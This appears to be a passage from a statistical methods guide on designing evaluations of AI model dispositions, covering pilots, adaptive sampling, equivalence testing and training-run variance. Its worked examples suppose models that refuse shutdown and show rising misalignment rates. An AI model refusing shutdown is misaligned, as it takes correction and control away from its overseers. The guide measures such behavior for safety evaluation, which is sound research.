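Testing a pretraining run thoroughly costs very little compared with the run itself. Chang and colleagues report that Madaan and colleagues used about 15,000 A100 GPU hours for each of their 7-billion-parameter runs. At an assumed $2 an hour, each run costs $30,000. The formula then recommends about 24,500 answers per run, which would cost $122.

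### Pilot studies

All these formulas require variance components, which the developer can estimate from a small pilot study. The developer then calculates the standard error of many possible designs and chooses the cheapest one that is precise enough. Messing did this for the safety benchmark AILuminate, comparing 360 designs by projected error and cost. On the knowledge test MMLU, a pilot with 30 questions indicated that the money should go first to the remaining 170 questions and then to new wordings. At large budgets, this plan had about half the error of one that used a single wording.

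One faulty prompt can also badly distort a pilot. A fifth wording in Messing's MMLU test lacked the instruction to answer with a letter, so the software cut off many answers before the model gave a letter. Messing excluded this wording. Scoring the cut-off answers as wrong would have raised the prompts' share of the variance from 2.7% to 70%, and the developer would have spent the budget on extra wordings because of a formatting error. Reading a sample of answers to each wording catches such mistakes.

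Pilots are much less reliable for estimating the variance between training runs. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) suggests a pilot of about 10 seeds. If 10 training runs have a standard deviation of 3 points, detecting a 3-point difference seems to need 16 runs per recipe, but given the 95% interval for the true standard deviation, the number could be anywhere from 8 to 53. If a pilot of three runs had the same standard deviation, the range would be 5 to 620.

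The developer can instead update the variance estimate as the study proceeds and add runs if the variance is larger than expected. Medical researchers call this an internal pilot. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* cautions that nobody knows how early such an estimate becomes stable enough to use. The decision to add runs should depend on the spread among runs, not on the measured difference between the models. A developer who keeps adding runs until the difference becomes significant will eventually get a significant result by chance.

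### Choosing prompts adaptively

Running every prompt the same number of times wastes samples on prompts whose outcome is already clear. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses earlier answers to choose the next prompt. The method keeps a probability distribution for each prompt's chance of producing the desired behavior and updates it after every answer. It then picks the prompt whose next answer is expected to most reduce the uncertainty in a summary, such as the number of prompts on which the model behaves well at least 90% of the time.

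Suppose the model refuses shutdown in all five answers to one question and accepts it in all five answers to a second. Starting from a flat prior, the probability that it accepts more than 90% of the time is about one in a million on the first question and 47% on the second. More answers to the first question are very unlikely to change the conclusion, so the method samples only the second from then on. If the first 20 answers to the second question are all acceptances, the probability rises to 89%.

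On two tests of AI agents, the method needed 43–44% fewer answers than equal sampling to estimate this kind of count, and on MT-Bench it needed less than half as many. It offered little advantage on a set of harmful requests, because the model behaved the same way on nearly all of them. It would probably also offer little advantage on a shutdown test where the model almost always accepts shutdown.

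Adaptive sampling reduces only sampling noise, which contributed 3% of the variance in the original shutdown design. It is therefore more useful for expensive tests with few questions, and for claims about individual prompts, than for comparisons of recipes. The developer also has to give each question's estimated rate equal weight in the average, because pooling all the answers would give more weight to the uncertain questions. An ordinary significance test is invalid if the developer applies it repeatedly and stops at the first positive result. If the developer checks the data five times, a test at the 5% level gives a false positive about 14% of the time.

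### Showing that nothing changed

Developers often want to show that an update left a disposition unchanged, but a non-significant result doesn't show this. With a standard error of 5.1 points, a true 5-point drop would come out non-significant about five times out of six.

In an equivalence test, the developer chooses a margin, the largest change that wouldn't matter. One test then checks whether the data rule out a drop larger than the margin, and another does the same for a rise. Both tests succeed at the 5% level exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the change lies within the margin in both directions. The interval is 90% because each test uses only one side of it.

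Kaplan reports the smallest margin that each comparison would pass. For the reasoning model with 75% harmful training data, the drift was −1.2 points with a standard error of about 1.1. The 90% interval runs from about −3.1 to +0.7, so the weights pass with a margin of 5 points. If training runs vary by 2 points, the standard error for the training recipe is 3.05 and the interval runs from −6.2 to +3.8, so the recipe fails with the same margin. Kaplan used 5 points as a reference but didn't fix it before measuring. Developers should fix the margin in advance, because they can always find one that passes after seeing the data.

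*The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* tests for equivalence across training runs. With three runs each, two of its variants had the same prediction error to within 0.01 (p = 0.003), a margin smaller than the 0.0153 gap to the next variant. Three runs were enough because repeated pretraining gave nearly identical prediction errors. Scores for dispositions usually vary more.

If two recipes are identical, they need about $17.1\,\sigma_R^2/\Delta^2$ runs each for an 80% chance of passing the equivalence test, where $\Delta$ is now the margin. With $\sigma_R = 3$ points, that is 18 runs each for a margin of 3 points and 7 for a margin of 5. If the recipes differ by 1 point, a margin of 3 takes about 28 runs each.

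### Rare behavior

Kaplan opens with a hypothetical study in which a model's misalignment rate rises from 0.4% to 0.9%. The rate has more than doubled, but detecting the change takes a large sample. For independent answers, the number per model is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2} = \frac{7.85 \times 0.0129}{0.005^2} \approx 4{,}000$$

With 500 answers from each model, the expected counts of misaligned answers are 2 and 4.5. The first model would give none about one time in seven.

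Answers to the same question aren't independent, and rare behavior often occurs mainly on a few questions. If this clustering triples the variance of the average, the comparison needs 12,000 answers per model. Asking a short list of questions more times won't fix this, because the result would still depend on whether the list contains the few that trigger the behavior.

Judge errors increase the number of answers needed, even when the judge errs at the same rate on both models. Suppose the judge wrongly labels 0.5% of harmless answers as misaligned. The measured rates become about 0.9% and 1.4%, and the comparison takes about 7,200 independent answers. It is practical here to have a person or a stronger judge check every flagged answer, since only about 1% of the answers need checking.

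If none of $n$ answers is misaligned, the upper 95% confidence limit on the rate of misaligned answers is about $3/n$. So 300 clean answers are compatible with a rate of 1%, and ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000. The developer can get more information from each answer by using a graded score or by choosing prompts that provoke the behavior more often, though a difference on provocative prompts may not carry over to ordinary use.

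### When retraining costs too much

A developer who can't repeat the whole recipe can repeat only the part that takes the least compute, such as fine-tuning from one pretrained base. This is the right experiment for comparing two fine-tuning recipes that will always start from that base, but it misses any variation between bases. In the data of Chang and colleagues, the developer would miss the 2.7-point component and see only the 2.1-point one. Ginjala and colleagues also started every run from the same trained weights, which they note removes initialization as a source of variation.

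Smaller models are another substitute, but their run variance may not match that of the full model. In tests by Ginjala and colleagues, error rates on one test set ranged over 8.57 points across six runs of a 2-billion-parameter speech model and 2.66 points across three runs of an 8-billion-parameter version. Correcting for the different numbers of runs gives standard deviations of roughly 3.4 and 1.6 points, so the smaller model would have overstated the larger one's standard deviation by a factor of about two. The comparison covers only one family of models, though, and three runs are few. A small model may also lack the behavior in question, in which case its runs will agree only because none of them shows it.

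Reusing an estimate of run variance from earlier work takes the least compute, but the variance can differ a lot under a new training recipe. When Ginjala and colleagues increased the training data from 460 to 960 hours of speech, the number of runs they needed to detect one difference between ethnic groups fell from five to one. They conclude that researchers have to estimate run variance separately for each training setup.

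A borrowed value is still useful for finding out how much run variance a conclusion can survive. Suppose a new model accepts shutdown 10 points less often than the old one, and the standard error for the weights alone is 2.9 points. The drop stays significant as a claim about the recipe as long as

$$\sqrt{2.9^2 + 2\sigma_R^2} < \frac{10}{1.96}$$

which requires $\sigma_R$ to be below about 3.0 points. The models of Chang and colleagues varied by 3.4 points within a recipe, so the developer shouldn't attribute this drop to the recipe without retraining. A 20-point drop would survive a run standard deviation of up to 6.9 points.

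### A procedure

1. Write down the claim and decide whether it concerns the weights or the recipe. Choose the smallest difference that would change a decision, and for a claim of no change, the margin. For shutdown, this might be 5 points.

2. Write as many different questions as possible. Assign several templates across them, and show any answer options in both orders.

3. Run a pilot on both models with about 30 questions, three wordings and five samples. Read some answers to every wording, and check that repeated requests return new answers instead of stored copies. Have the judge label some answers twice.

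4. Estimate the question, wording and sampling components, and use Miller's formula to find the number of questions. If a second judge changes the measured difference, add judges before adding questions.

5. For a claim about the recipe, train each recipe at least three times, and preferably five, with new training seeds. Calculate the number of runs from $15.7\,\sigma_R^2/\Delta^2$ and the number of answers per run from the cost formula. Repeat the calculation with the upper limit for $\sigma_R$ to see how bad the shortfall could be.

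6. If the number of runs is unaffordable, limit the claim to the weights, and report the largest run variance at which the claim about the recipe would still hold.

7. Fix the design and the analysis before collecting the main data. Keep failed training runs in the results, since they are part of what the recipe produces.

8. For the weights, calculate the difference on each question and base the standard error on the scatter of those differences, treating all wordings and samples of a question as one unit. For the recipe, include the scatter between run averages as well, with the larger multiplier for few runs.

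9. Report the difference with its 95% interval, the 90% interval if the claim is that nothing changed, and the minimum detectable difference. Give the numbers of runs, questions, wordings and samples separately, because 2,000 answers can come from designs whose standard errors differ by almost a factor of two.
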